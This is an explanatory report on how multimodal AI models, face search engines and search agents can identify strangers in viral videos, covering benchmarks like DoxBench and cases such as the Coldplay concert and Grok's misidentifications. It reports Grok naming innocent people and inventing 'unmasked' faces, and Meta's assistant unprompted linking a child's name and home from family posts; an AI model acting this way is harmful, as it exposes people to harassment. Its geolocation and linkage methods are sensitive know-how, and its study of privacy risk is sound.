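# Multimodal AI models and the identification of strangers in viral videos

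## What it takes to identify a stranger from a video

Identifying a stranger from a video means working out the name, and often the employer or address, of someone known only from the footage. Publishing these details without consent is called doxxing. Viewers identified strangers long before AI, by recognising a street, a uniform or an old classmate. Face search engines, which match an uploaded face against photos collected from the web, made this faster. Since 2023 the public has also had vision-language models, which take images or video together with text and answer in text. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models.

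In an invented example, a shop worker argues with a customer for forty seconds while a bystander films. The worker wears a green apron with half a logo showing. A bus stop and part of a shop front across the street are visible through the window behind the counter. The bystander posts the clip, it spreads, and some viewers want to know who the worker is.

Viewers trying to identify a worker in a video might ask where it was filmed, whose face it shows, and who employs the worker. An answer to one question helps with the others. For example, a chain's logo narrows the place to its branches, and an address narrows the employer to the businesses there. Only the face can lead directly to a name, but the place and employer together can narrow the candidates to a staff of perhaps a dozen. That may be enough to harm the worker, because an angry viewer who has the shop's address doesn't need a name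 to find them.

### What a vision-language model does with a frame

The model receives the clip as a series of still images. According to Google's documentation, Gemini's software takes one frame per second by default, so the forty-second argument becomes about forty images. A logo that is legible for a fraction of a second can fall between two of them. Several newer Gemini models also have an "agentic" mode, in which the model selects which moments to load and at what frame rate and resolution.

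*Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes how a family of open-weight models processes each frame. Anyone can download the files for these models and run them without the developer's controls. A vision encoder turns the picture into a grid of numerical features, and a small network compresses each two-by-two block of the grid into one "visual token". A language model then reads these tokens along with the words of the question and writes an answer. It can transcribe the half-logo, describe the apron and suggest which cities have bus stops like that one. It does not look anything up in this process, so the answer depends on what the tokens preserve and what the model learned in training.

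Models do learn some people's names in training, because the web is full of captioned photos. Hintersdorf, Struppek and colleagues tested this in *Does CLIP Know My Face?* (2022) on CLIP, a simpler relative of today's chat models that scores how well a caption fits a picture. They gave it several photos of one person and a long list of possible names, and checked whether it chose the right name. It could do so even when the person appeared in only 75 of the 2.8 million image-caption pairs used in training. This was easier than naming a stranger, because the right name was on the list and the people were celebrities.

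Reports on GPT-4 from 2023 are consistent with this. According to Biometric Update's *ChatGPT facial recognition potential makes OpenAI nervous*, an OpenAI researcher said that the model could identify public figures, such as people with a Wikipedia page, but did not match faces to photos on the web. The Decoder's *OpenAI doesn't want GPT-4 to be used for facial recognition* reported that it did not recognise people with few images online. The shop worker is almost certainly one of those people. If a model names the worker anyway, it may have made the name up, a risk that already worried OpenAI in 2023.

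### What a face search engine does instead

A face search engine crawls web pages, finds the faces in the photos and computes a face embedding for each, which is a list of numbers designed so that photos of the same person get similar lists. When someone uploads a picture, the engine computes its embedding and looks for the closest ones in its index. PimEyes, the best-known engine open to the public, once reported 900 million unique faces from 150 million websites, according to a press report kept by the AI Incident Database. On its page *Face Search And Reverse Image Search Engine*, the company now advertises billions of images and results in under five seconds.

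PimEyes returns links to websites, not names. "We identify websites that identify images similar to the search material," its chief executive told Allyn (2023), in *'Too dangerous'*. This gives the person in the photo little protection, because the linked pages often let a searcher identify that person by name or organisation, according to *PimEyes*, a guide to the tool by the investigative group Bellingcat.

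So the engine can find people whom no AI model has learned to name. If the worker appears in a team photo on a football club's website, that one picture may be enough, provided the engine has indexed it. A vision-language model working from memory would need to have been trained on the face and the name together, probably many times. But the engine can't use clues like the apron or the bus stop.

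A user can also give a vision-language model two photos and ask whether they show the same person. Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel (2025) tested open models on this task in *Benchmarking Multimodal Large Language Models for Face Recognition*, using standard test sets where guessing scores 50%. The best model averaged 81%, against 97% for a specialised face recognition model. They tested no commercial models, and the field has moved since, so 81% is best read as a minimum for current models. Such models have another weakness when used for search. In *Demographic Fairness in Multimodal LLMs* (2026), only four of the models tested gave similarity scores fine enough to keep wrong acceptances to one in a thousand.

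### Two photos, or a whole collection

Face matching covers two tasks that go wrong in different ways. *A Survey of Face Recognition* (2022) gives the standard definitions. In one-to-one verification, the system measures the similarity of two embeddings and accepts the pair if the similarity passes a threshold. In one-to-many identification, it compares one face with everyone in a collection and returns the best match above the threshold, or "not recognised" if there is none.

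The false match rate (FMR) is the share of comparisons between different people that a system wrongly accepts as the same person. A rate that is excellent for two photos can be poor for a large collection. NIST's *Relating 1:1 and 1:N False Positive Rates*, from the US standards agency that tests face recognition systems, gives the chance of at least one false hit in a collection of N people as

1 − (1 − FMR)^N

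If the FMR is one in a million, a search of 1,000 strangers returns at least one false hit about 0.1% of the time, and a search of a million does so about 63% of the time. In an index of 900 million faces, about 900 strangers would pass the threshold. The formula assumes that a search is N separate comparisons, but NIST cautions that a significant minority of algorithms work differently, and some of them hold the false hit rate steady as the collection grows. An operator can also reduce false hits by raising the threshold, but the search will then miss more true matches.

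A viral clip adds two difficulties. The first is that the worker may not be in the collection, in which case even the top-ranked match is the wrong person. *Are you In or Out (of gallery)?* (2025) proposes checking how other photos of the top-ranked person rank in the same search, which can help tell a real match from a similar face. The second is picture quality. *Impact of Blur and Resolution on Demographic Disparities in 1-to-Many Facial Identification* (2023) found that false identifications rose dramatically once blur passed a certain level or resolution fell below one. A frame of someone gesturing in a compressed phone video may well be that poor. Ordinary searches also return wrong matches. One set of sample PimEyes results that Allyn published included pictures of people other than the one searched for.

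### Clues other than the face

Contextual identification, which means naming someone from clothing, signs, companions or the event instead of the face, is older than chatbots. *Person Recognition in Personal Photo Collections* (2017) used body shape, attributes such as age, and the scene to identify people who had turned away from the camera. *Unifying Identification and Context Learning for Person Recognition* (2018) added social context, meaning the events people usually attend and the people they usually appear with, which only show up across several photos. Both systems needed an album in which someone had already labelled the same people.

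A vision-language model can interpret a detail such as an apron without a collection of reference photos, because it can draw on general knowledge of brands, uniforms and street furniture. Such details usually reveal only a category, such as "works for this chain". Identifying a particular person requires linkage, which means connecting separate pieces of information to the same individual.

*MultiPriv* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2025) builds a test around this distinction, with 40 synthetic people and more than 50 models. It describes identification as two functions. The first maps an image to a set of attributes, such as an apron, a location or a rough age. The second maps those attributes to a particular person, or to nobody. The paper's risk formula assigns nearly all the harm to the second function and almost none to attributes that stay unlinked. That seems right for a medical record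 with no name on it, but it seems to understate the risk of revealing the address of the shop where the worker will be tomorrow.

Linkage also makes old information more harmful. In *From Weak Cues to Real Identities* (2026), Ko, Jeong and colleagues gave an AI system with web access search histories that AOL had released in anonymised form. The system identified ten of the users by name, and these identifications were confirmed by hand against public evidence. Naming the users tied them to every query in their histories, including any about illness, debt or family trouble.

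### What web search adds

An agent is a model that carries out several steps by itself, using tools such as web search. For the invented clip, an agent could in principle use search to get from "a chain with a green apron" to a list of branches, or to find a local news item that mentions the staff. Agents can also search by image. *SimpleSearch-VL* (2026) describes a system that uses image search to find a possible answer and web pages to confirm it, with public figures and films as examples. An agent with these tools still can't search for faces as widely as a face search engine can, unless someone connects it to one.

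The cleanest measurement of how much web search helps comes from a study of text. Wen and Li (2026), in *AgentDoxx*, wrote 822 synthetic interviews based on real people, removed the direct identifiers and asked models to name the interviewee. Search improved both precision and recall for all four models they tested with and without it. Three open-weight models named 15 to 28% of the interviewees from memory, and two of them, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 Flash, named 47 to 48% with search. The hard part was finding the right page. Once the person appeared in a search result, the agents got the name right 91% of the time, but even the best agent's search results included the person for only 53% of the interviews.

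These people had introduced themselves on Reddit and linked to their own web pages, so they were far easier to find than a typical shop worker. The result is also about text, and visual clues in a video, such as a recognizable street, may work differently. For images, *Towards Context-Aware Image Anonymization with Multi-Agent Reasoning* (2026) cites a median location error of 5.46 km for OpenAI's o3 working alone and 1.09 km with web search and zoom. The two figures come from different sets of photos, so the difference between them doesn't show how much the tools helped.

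In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (2026), Lermen, Paleka and colleagues paid between $1 and $4 per profile to have an AI agent try to identify someone from a written description, a price a casual viewer can afford.

### Can, will, and easier than before

Arguments about this subject often treat three claims as one: that a model can do a step of the identification, that it will do that step when a user asks, and that it makes the whole task easier than existing tools do. Each can be true while the others are false.

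OpenAI's early tests show how easily a model's ability to identify people can be confused with its willingness to do so. OpenAI's *GPT-4V(ision) System Card* (2023) reports separate tests for refusal and accuracy. On requests to identify people in photos, OpenAI steered the model to refuse more than 98% of the time and brought its accuracy to 0%. The accuracy tests offered five possible answers, so random guessing would have scored about 20%. The score of zero reflects the model's refusal to answer and does not show whether it could have recognised the faces.

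When Wen and Li added an instruction not to identify anyone, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview went from naming 96.5% of a sample of interviewees to naming none. Its searches still brought up the interviewee's name in 62% of the interviews.

Whether a model makes it easier to identify a stranger depends on what people can already do without it. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues set out a framework for judging marginal risk, the risk a model adds beyond what existing tools already allow. According to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), most current evaluations still do not systematically compare models with existing tools.

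How much risk a model appears to add depends on the baseline. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) recommends studies that compare what people achieve with and without AI. It warns against comparing new models only with earlier ones, because each release could look like a small step while the total risk kept growing. *Doxing via the Lens* (Luo, Lu and colleagues, 2025) used a human baseline for geolocation, which means working out where a photo was taken from what it shows. It compared models with 268 people who could search the internet but had little practice at the task. Those people are a reasonable stand-in for one nosy viewer but a poor one for the audience of a viral clip, where one viewer in a million may already know the place.

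PimEyes, the existing tool for searching by face, is already strong. Koever (2026) reported in *Ein Verbot, das niemand durchsetzt* that it was still running in October 2026 despite an EU ban on certain face databases. A general-purpose model that is worse at matching faces adds little. It could help more with identifying the place and the employer and connecting the two, which otherwise takes a patient person with a search engine.

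Different kinds of evidence support different conclusions. Case reports, such as 404 Media's *The End of Privacy is a Taylor Swift Fan TikTok Account*, about a TikTok user who ran face searches on people in viral clips, show that strangers do get identified and how it affects them. They give no success rate, because failed attempts go unreported, and they often leave unclear which tool made the identification. Experiments with known answers show what a model can do, but only on the photos the researchers chose. Company policies show what a developer forbids, and refusal tests show whether a particular version of a model refuses an explicit request. Decomposition studies split a task that a model would refuse into steps that each look harmless, to test whether the model still refuses when nobody states the goal. Only a comparison with people using the older tools can show that a model has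 made identification easier.

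## Documented cases of people identified, rightly or wrongly

In most of the well-known cases from 2023 to 2026, viewers or a face search engine supplied the name, and no report credits a vision-language model. The exceptions mostly involve chatbots built into social networks. Grok, the chatbot on X, misidentified people in at least three cases. Meta's assistant correctly named two children, apparently by using years of their relatives' posts.

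### Viewers who looked for an employer

In July 2025 the "kiss cam" at a Coldplay concert in Massachusetts showed a man with his arms around a woman on the big screen. He ducked, she covered her face, and a TikTok of the moment drew 100 million views within days. Within a day viewers had identified the two as the chief executive and the head of human resources of a US software company. The company later confirmed their identities, according to an Associated Press report in Sentinel Colorado.

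As far as anyone has reported, people made this identification without AI. DW and The Daily Beast's *Coldplay Kiss Cam Reveals Tech CEO Desperately Disentangling From Clinch* both credit "internet sleuths" and mention no tool. The Daily Beast adds that professional headshots appeared to confirm the names, so once someone had suggested who the two were, comparing photos by eye may have been enough. An acquaintance could easily have made the suggestion. Miller, in *The ritual shaming of the woman at the Coldplay concert*, reports that someone texted the woman a screenshot of the TikTok at about four that morning, so somebody with her number had probably already recognised her. The Associated Press makes only the general observation that AI has made it easier to find almost anyone in an online post.

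The chief executive resigned that weekend. The woman told Miller that the company had asked her to come back after an investigation, but she felt she could no longer do the job and negotiated her resignation. Someone had published her contact details, and for weeks she received 500 or 600 calls a day, along with death threats. She had security cameras installed, and the local police increased their patrols. Four months after the concert, a stranger recognised her at a petrol station and insulted her.

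Viewers also misidentified a third person near the couple as another employee of the company, and many posts attacked that employee. The company said that she had not been at the concert and that no other employee appeared in the video. Knowing the couple's employer may have encouraged this mistake, since it gave viewers a short list of colleagues to choose from, which did not include the person in the video.

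Seven weeks later, at a baseball game in Miami, a fan confronted a father over a home-run ball he had given to his son, and the father handed it over. Viewers first misidentified the fan as a woman in New Jersey, and also got the fan's employer wrong. They harassed the woman for about a day and a half, and her full name trended on X, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Phillies Karen's identity is internet vigilantes' latest target* (2025). She replied on Facebook that she had been nowhere near Florida and was about 20 years older than the fan.

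People then claimed that the woman was an administrator in the Hammonton, New Jersey, school district, which employed no such person. Blad (2025), in *'Phillies Karen'*, describes the effect on the district, which has four schools and no communications director. Administrators woke to dozens of calls, emails and posts demanding that they fire the woman, and two people filed formal harassment complaints through the district's website. The superintendent and the school board president knew every administrator by sight, so they knew at once that the claim was false. They published a denial, joking that anyone from Hammonton would have caught the ball bare-handed. Within two days the post had 14,000 reactions, and people were calling to congratulate the district instead.

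Thompson (2025), in *"Phillies Karen" Was NOT fired by Public School District*, debunked an expanded version of the story in which the district had already fired her. Five days after the game, nobody had correctly identified the fan. No report specifies which tools the searchers used, or whether they used any.

The Philadelphia Inquirer lists other attempts by crowds to identify people. Viewers correctly identified a Polish businessman who had taken a tennis player's hat before a child could reach it, and he apologised and returned it. They also found the employer of a man filmed heckling a Green Bay Packers fan in Philadelphia, and he lost his job. But in 2023, after a customer's racist rant in a Pennsylvania pizzeria went viral, social media users named three women who had nothing to do with it. They published the women's phone numbers and addresses, and the women received threatening calls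 and emails. The police twice warned the public to stop, and later named the customer and charged her.

None of these accounts reports that anyone used AI to find a name. Blad mentions that new AI platforms have added to misinformation about schools, but only as a general trend. Someone may have run a face search or asked a chatbot without saying so, but a large audience that includes a few people who know the person in the video is enough to explain the correct names. A single confident post can start a false identification.

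### Face search as entertainment

In September 2023, 404 Media reported on a TikTok account with 90,000 followers that used a face search engine to identify people its audience didn't know. Its owner picked targets from other viral videos or from viewers' suggestions in the comments. The resulting videos, which reached millions, gave each person's full name and social media profile, and sometimes their employer. IAPP's *Social account uses facial recognition to dox other users* (2023) names the search engine as PimEyes.

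A specialised face search engine did the matching, and the reports mention no language model. The names seem to have been right at least for the people who spoke to 404 Media, one of whom "felt a bit violated really". It is unknown how often searches failed, because failed searches were unlikely to be posted as videos.

TikTok declined to remove the account, saying it broke no rule because the information was already public, although a content moderation expert pointed to TikTok's own policy against doxxing. The account used information that was already somewhere on the web to identify people who had been anonymous to viewers. 404 Media reported in a follow-up that the owner deleted dozens of videos a week after the first report, apparently by choice. The deletion can't have helped much for people whose names had already reached millions.

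In September 2026, a prank creator with 225,000 TikTok followers spotted a man shopping with his partner at a Walmart. According to Wilkins (2026), in *Influencers Are Using Meta's AI-Glasses to Film Manipulative Feel-Good Slop*, the creator used his phone to photograph the man and ran the face through a facial recognition site, which led to the man's social media accounts and revealed that he wrote novels. The creator then greeted him by his first name and claimed to love his book, filming the encounter with Meta's smart glasses.

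The name given for the shopper was correct. Tech Times UK's *Meta AI Glasses Turn a Stranger's Face Into Viral Content* (2026) reports that the clip drew more than 60 million views and 30,000 comments, and calls the genre "joybait", meaning content that uses heartwarming moments to get shares. Hundreds of supportive comments appeared under the shopper's book on a writing site, and his own TikTok account grew. But he had no say in whether tens of millions of people learned who he was, and the same search would have worked for someone who meant him harm. These benefits are therefore a weak answer to the privacy complaint, though some viewers accepted them as one.

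Headlines about the clip focused on the glasses, although they played no part in the identification. The creator took the searchable photo with an ordinary phone. Meta's safeguard for bystanders is a white light on the glasses that blinks during recording, and the company says that covering it disables the camera. Even a working light can't warn people that a phone is photographing them. Neither report mentions a vision-language model, and both rely largely on the clip for their account of the method. Tech Times UK notes that joybait can be staged, though neither report suggests that this encounter was.

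### A language model added to face search

In 2024, two Harvard students built I-XRAY, which combined Meta's Ray-Ban glasses with the face search engine PimEyes, a language model and public records. It could find a stranger's name and, in some cases, their home address, phone number and relatives. According to 404 Media's *Someone Put Facial Recognition Tech onto Meta's Smart Glasses*, the students said they wanted to raise awareness and would not release the code. They instead published advice on how to get out of the databases, and the Harvard Library Innovation Lab passed it on.

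The Star's *The glasses that know your name* (2024), a reprint of a New York Times article, gives the most useful account of how well the students' system worked. The system took four days to build. It needed about a minute and a half per person and worked on about a third of the people the students tried, although the demonstration video makes it look instant and reliable.

In the video, one of the students approached a man waiting for a train and mentioned the man's past work as a journalist. The details were right, and the man assumed he had met a reader. A month later, a friend told him that he was in a viral video. A Meta spokesman had pointed out that the glasses have a recording light, but the man had not noticed it. The spokesman had also said that the same thing would work with any camera, which the Walmart clip later confirmed.

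PimEyes matched the faces, and the language model only read the text that came back and suggested a name and an occupation, which a person using a face search engine normally does by hand. Automating this step saves perhaps a few minutes per face, which matters little when identifying one stranger but adds up for someone who wants to search every face in a station. The user can also be standing in front of the person, doing something else, while the search runs.

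The one-in-three success rate is the only one available for any of these cases, and it is rough. The students reported it themselves, and the article does not give the number of people they tried to identify. They tested the system partly around Harvard, where people probably have more photos and professional profiles online than the average person in a viral clip. But they used 2024 tools and spent four days programming. The rate also covers the whole process, so it is impossible to tell from it whether failures came from a blurred frame, a face missing from the index, or a language model that took the wrong name from a page.

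### Meta AI and a family's old posts

Linkage, rather than face matching, seems to explain what happened to a mother in Utah in September 2026. She posted a video of herself and her young daughter singing in the car. The girl's face was visible, but the mother did not say her name. She told Harrison Dupré (2026, *Mother Horrified When Meta's AI Scours Instagram and Facebook for Invasive Information*) that none of her existing posts on the account named her children. The video also appeared on Facebook, where Meta's built-in assistant suggested a question underneath it about who the child was.

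When she clicked on it, the answer named the girl in the video and her sister, who did not appear in it. More suggestions followed, about the children's ages and where the family lived. For the ages, the assistant used birthday posts and birth announcements, including a newborn photo that a grandmother had shared. The mother said it then worked out where she lives now by combining old posts about places she had lived with newer posts, although the video carried no location. Tech Times UK's *'Are You F\*\*\*ing Kidding Me?'* (2026) also reports her claim that she had deleted one of the photos years earlier, and cites a Yahoo Tech report that some of the details could have led someone to the children's school.

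In this case, an AI system did do the work, without being asked. A stranger would have had to think of going through several relatives' accounts across several years, and have the patience to do it. The assistant presented the result as a follow-up question.

The case provides little evidence about whether the assistant can recognise a child. The suggested question mentioned a passenger, so the system had presumably processed the video or something written about it. But it didn't have to match the girl's face to anything, because her mother's account was attached to the post and led to the mother's relatives. A bystander's video of an unknown person has no such link to that person's family.

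It is also unclear what anyone else would have seen. Meta said that the feature answers from information the user can already access, and a mother can presumably see more of her family's posts than a stranger. If the restriction works as described, a stranger would have received a less detailed answer, though grandparents often post publicly. Meta accepted that the mother should not have received these prompts and said it had fixed the problem. The evidence for the rest of her account is her own recording and screenshots of the exchange, which she posted in a video that was viewed 5.6 million times.

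### Wrong names from Grok

Grok's users can ask it about a picture in a public thread, where everyone reading can see the answer. In July 2025, Grok claimed to identify a woman in a screenshot from a video. It tagged an X account and accused its user of celebrating the deaths of children in that month's floods in Texas. NPR found what appears to be the same video posted on TikTok as early as 2021, and the tagged account appeared to have no connection with the woman (*Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'*, 2025). CBS News reported that users told Grok it had the wrong person and seemed to be taking its information from far-right troll accounts. If they were right about the source, the name came from the text surrounding the picture and had little to do with her face.

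In December 2025, after a deadly attack on a Hanukkah gathering at Bondi Beach in Sydney, Grok misdescribed a video of a bystander tackling one of the attackers. According to Republic World (2025), Grok told a user that the clip looked like an old viral video of a man climbing a palm tree, and suggested that it might be staged. Grok also misidentified a photo of the injured bystander as one of an Israeli hostage.

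The most serious of these errors came in June 2026, after an English police force released bodycam footage of officers arresting a student who had been stabbed and who later died. The footage caused national anger. The force did not name the officers, but users of X spread the names of two people who had not been at the arrest, and Grok gave the same names. One of the two had left the force more than a year before the arrest.

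The woman described the next hours to the British fact-checking charity Full Fact in *'It escalated to a quite horrendous point'*. At first she saw one or two nasty comments and was not especially worried. Four or five hours later, thousands of people were posting about her, some saying that she should not be alive. The police moved her to a safe location. Q Radio reports that the home secretary had already spoken of a male officer, also wrongly linked to the case, who had to relocate with his family.

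It is unclear how Grok arrived at the names, which makes it hard to judge what the model added. BBC News' *Woman falsely identified as officer in Nowak case 'scared for safety'* found later posts in which Grok called the error a "mistake in visual identification", which would mean that it wrongly matched the footage to a photo. But a chatbot generates such an explanation in the same way as any other answer, so it is weak evidence of what went wrong. Full Fact's account suggests a simpler explanation. Grok may just have repeated a few earlier posts that had used an old photo to link the woman to the arrest.

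If so, people made the false identification, but the chatbot still contributed substantially by giving it credibility. The woman told Full Fact that people were treating Grok as a fact-checking tool. A user who asks it to check a rumour may mistake a confident repetition of the rumour's wording for independent confirmation.

### An invented face in Minneapolis

On 7 January 2026, a masked federal immigration agent shot and killed a woman in Minneapolis while bystanders filmed. Within hours, users on X were asking Grok to remove the agent's mask in images. This practice, called AI unmasking, uses an image generator to invent the hidden part of a covered face. The footage contains no information about what was under the mask, so the generator can only produce a plausible face that fits the visible part. Hany Farid, who analyses digital images at the University of California, Berkeley, told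 NPR that the result can be visually clear and still useless for identifying anyone (*AI images and internet rumors spread confusion about ICE agent*, 2026).

One Facebook post presented such an image as a real photo and asked for help identifying the man. A false name soon circulated alongside the pictures, and at least two men with that name became targets, though neither had any link to the shooting. *Viral AI images spur false claims about ICE agent* (Tuquero, 2026) reports that one of them, a gun shop owner in another state, woke to find his Facebook page under attack, and that Meta then removed his personal account and quickly rejected his appeal. The other was a newspaper publisher, whose paper said it believed the posts were part of a coordinated disinformation campaign.

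AI clearly produced at least some of the faces, but it is unknown whether AI had anything to do with the name. NPR could not establish where the name came from, and Tuquero could not establish which accounts first shared the images. The shop owner saw no great likeness between himself and the invented face, and pointed out that he has 20 inches of hair. Tuquero, however, says he resembles it, so someone may have searched for a lookalike, by hand or with a face search engine. Such a search can work as designed and still return an innocent person, because the face it starts from belongs to nobody. Someone could equally have made up the name.

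Several news organisations, including NPR, soon published the agent's real name. Senior officials had said publicly that a car had dragged the same agent in an earlier incident, and the details they gave matched a federal court filing that named him. This is a traditional form of contextual identification, which connects two public statements about one event and needs no picture of his face. A model with web search could perhaps have made the same connection, but there is no report that one did.

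### What the reports leave out

The woman at the concert, who was correctly identified, and the former police officer, who was misidentified, both received threats. A more accurate tool would prevent misidentifications like the former officer's, but it would also expose more people like the woman at the concert.

Failed searches rarely make the news, so these cases can't show how often searches succeed. I-XRAY failed on about two people in three by the students' own estimate, but anyone who saw only the video would have thought it worked on everybody. Nobody has a comparable figure for the TikTok account, or for the many viewers who must have put a frame from a viral clip into a chatbot and got nothing useful back.

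Some successes go unreported too. The man at the train station learned what had happened to him only because the students published their video. A stalker who identified someone the same way would have no reason to tell anybody, and the victim might never find out how the stalker did it. Press coverage therefore misses both failures and successes, and it is hard to say which it misses more.

Collections of cases have the same gaps. The AI Incident Database's *Grok Reportedly Generated False 'Unmasked' Images of ICE Agent* is based on a single news report, the one from NPR. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries, runs a monitor that collects incidents automatically from the news. Its entry on I-XRAY, *Harvard Students Use Meta Ray-Ban Glasses for AI-Powered Doxing* (2024), classes the project as an "AI incident". That is fair, since face recognition is a form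 of AI, but it means that a rising count of such incidents could reflect more face searches, more chatbots or more interest from journalists.

The evidence in these cases is weakest on how much a vision-language model contributed. The I-XRAY students came closest to showing this because they could say what each component did, but they never reported a comparison with a person doing the reading by hand. For the crowd cases, there is no record of what the searchers already knew, whether they used a model, or what they asked it.

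The baseball fan's case, however, is weak evidence that naming a stranger from a clip was not yet easy for anyone with a chatbot in September 2025. Television cameras had filmed her, and the many people who wanted her name had access to face search engines and chatbots that accept images. After five days, they had produced several wrong names and no right one. Perhaps few of them tried the tools, or the tools refused, or she had hardly any photos online. But if identifying her had been easy, somebody would probably have done it.

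## Experiments on locating a photo or video

Everyone who tried to name the baseball fan already knew that she had been in a stadium in Miami. Many clips of strangers have no stated location, so someone who wants a name may first have to work out where the footage was shot. Vision-language models are fairly good at this. Given an ordinary outdoor photo, the better ones usually identify the right region and often the right city. In most tests they place only 10% to 25% of photos within a kilometre of the true location, though the best model in one test did so for 61% of a set in which most photos contained text.

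### From clues to a place

Large features of a scene, such as palm trees, dry hills and strong light, narrow the guess to a region. Lane markings, number plates and the language on signs suggest a country. Smaller details, such as a shop name or an unusual lamp post, can then identify the exact spot.

Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Not Where You Think*, counted the clues in the output of Google's Gemini 3 Flash when it located a photo correctly. Signs were among the clues for 69% of guesses within 1 km, and small pieces of infrastructure for 66%. For guesses accurate only to within 200 km, the most common clues were the type of environment (80%), the plants (75%) and the climate (75%). One photo showed a modern shopping street with three legible shop names. The buildings and road markings suggested an American suburb, and the combination of shops matched a single district of Austin,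 Texas.

In the invented clip of the shop worker, the shop front across the street might show exactly where the clip was filmed if enough of its name was legible.

Counts like these are weak evidence, because a model's written explanation may leave out whatever determined the answer. Covering a clue and asking again is a better test. Luo and colleagues did this with a photo of a church in Suzhou, China. OpenAI's o3 named the church when a distinctive steel cross was visible, but only the city when the cross was covered. In photos with several good clues, covering one was sometimes not enough.

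A model can also give a clue too much weight. Columbia Journalism Review's *Why AI Models Are Bad at Verifying Photos* (2025) describes a news photo of people walking through floods in Valencia, Spain. The chatbot Perplexity used a number plate, the style of the buildings and the muddy brown water to identify the correct city. Grok picked up many of the same clues, but one person was wearing a "Venice Beach" T-shirt, and Grok placed the flood in Venice, Italy.

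### DoxBench

The most detailed of these experiments on private photos used DoxBench, a test set on which Luo and colleagues compared models with people. The researchers took 500 photos, mostly in and around six Californian cities, with iPhones that recorded the true coordinates. They posed in more than 100 of them. Because the photos were taken for the test, a model was unlikely to have seen them in training.

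The photos fall into three levels of privacy risk. Level 1 shows an identifiable person away from home. Level 2 shows a home or the area right beside it, such as a fenced yard, with no identifiable person as the main subject. Level 3 shows an identifiable person at a home. A separate group of 46 "mirror" photos reveals the location mainly through reflections, for example in the side of a car. The idea for this group came from a case in which a stalker found a Japanese pop singer's address from the reflections in her eyes.

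A guess counted as precise if it fell within 564 metres (1,850 feet) of the true spot, the distance that California's privacy law uses to define precise location. The seven reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, located an average of 11.6% of the photos this precisely with one guess and 15.0% with three. With three guesses, GPT-5 had the highest rate at 22.0%, barely ahead of Gemini 2.5 Pro.

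These averages count unanswered photos as misses, and some models answered very few. The table gives the results for one guess, with the paper's own score, GLARE, in the last column.

| | Answered | Median error when answered | Within 564 m | GLARE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 268 people | 99.1% | 37.2 km | 6.0% | 1,310 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (reasoning) | 84.5% | 4.6 km | 19.7% | 1,702 |
| GPT-5 (reasoning) | 78.4% | 4.4 km | 17.4% | 1,634 |
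| o3 (reasoning) | 80.8% | 5.5 km | 14.7% | 1,629 |
| GPT-4.1 | 83.5% | 6.1 km | 13.8% | 1,647 |
| o4-mini (reasoning) | 53.8% | 7.0 km | 12.1% | 1,106 |
| QvQ-Max (reasoning) | 66.7% | 24.0 km | 9.3% | 1,025 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 88.8% | 30.9 km | 7.5% | 1,219 |
| GPT-4o | 13.0% | 0.4 km | 6.0% | 390 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 24.0% | 30.0 km | 5.3% | 401 |
| Claude Opus 4 (reasoning) | 15.6% | 3.4 km | 4.9% | 328 |
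| Claude Sonnet 4 | 23.4% | 9.6 km | 4.9% | 445 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 34.4% | 26.3 km | 3.5% | 566 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 (reasoning) | 9.5% | 1.0 km | 3.3% | 265 |

The researchers counted a response as an answer only if it gave an address in the form they had asked for, so a missing answer was not always a refusal. GPT-4o answered for only about one photo in eight, but almost half of those answers were within 564 metres of the correct location. It may have answered only for the easy photos, in which case it would have done worse on the rest.

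Accuracy fell as the setting became more private. The average share of single guesses within 564 metres dropped by 11 percentage points from Level 1 to Level 2, and by almost 3 more from Level 2 to Level 3. It was 3.5% on the mirror photos. The models did worst on the photos that could do the most harm, but a clip of a stranger in a public place is closest to Level 1, where they did best.

The models found the right city much more often than the right street. After the researchers removed outliers, 99% of o3's answers were in the right metropolitan area. Even with three guesses, Gemini 2.5 Pro found the right census block, which is roughly a street, for only 42 of the 500 photos.

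California is unusually well photographed, so Luo and colleagues also tested the models on 50 Street View scenes from cities across the United States. They report a higher average there, 19.6% within 564 metres, but it includes a version of o3 with web search, which the main test did not allow. The four models without search averaged about 16%, the same as on the main set. The extra scenes were all Level 3, so matching the earlier average is still a good result, but it is not clear evidence that the models do better outside California.

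### What GLARE measures

GLARE combines how often a model answers with how close its answers are. Its unit is the bit, and each bit halves the area in which someone would still have to search. The formula is

GLARE = 100 × [H + V × log₂(A ÷ (π × median error × mean error))]

V is the share of photos that the model answers, and A is the land area of the Earth, 148 million square kilometres. H accounts for what someone could learn from whether the model answers at all. It equals −V log₂ V − (1 − V) log₂(1 − V), which is zero for a model that always answers and peaks at one bit for a model that answers half the time. The factor of 100 only makes the numbers larger, but the paper still calls the result bits.

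Suppose a model always answers, with a median error of 5 km and a mean error of 100 km. Then V is 1 and H is 0. The remaining search area is π × 5 × 100, or about 1,570 square kilometres. The Earth's land area is about 94,000 times larger. Log₂ of 94,000 is about 16.5, so the model scores 16.5 bits, or 1,650 on the paper's scale.

The formula uses both the median and the mean error because either can be misleading on its own. A model that is usually close but sometimes picks the wrong continent has a small median error but a very large mean error.

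On this reading, the models' advantage over people looks modest. Luo and colleagues left out the Claude models because they answered so rarely, and the other five reasoning models averaged 1,419, against 1,310 for the 268 people. The difference is 1.1 bits, which means the models left slightly less than half as much area to search, on average. Eight of the 13 models placed a larger share of their guesses within 564 metres than the people did, one of them barely, which supports the paper's summary that most of the models were better than non-experts. By GLARE, however, only four of the 13 beat the people with a single guess.

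GLARE also mixes a model's ability to locate photos with how often it gives an answer. GPT-4o's low score comes almost entirely from the photos for which it gave no answer.

### Why other tests give such different numbers

Grainge, Waheed and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Geolocation Capabilities, Limitations and Societal Risks of Generative Vision-Language Models*, tested 25 models on four sets of images. The best model, GPT-4.1, came within 1 km of the right place on 61% of the images that resembled social media posts. On 500 street views from around the world, it came within 100 km on only 11.6%. The DoxBench average was also 11.6%, but a circle with a radius of 100 km is about the size of Belgium and has more than 30,000 times the area of the DoxBench circle.

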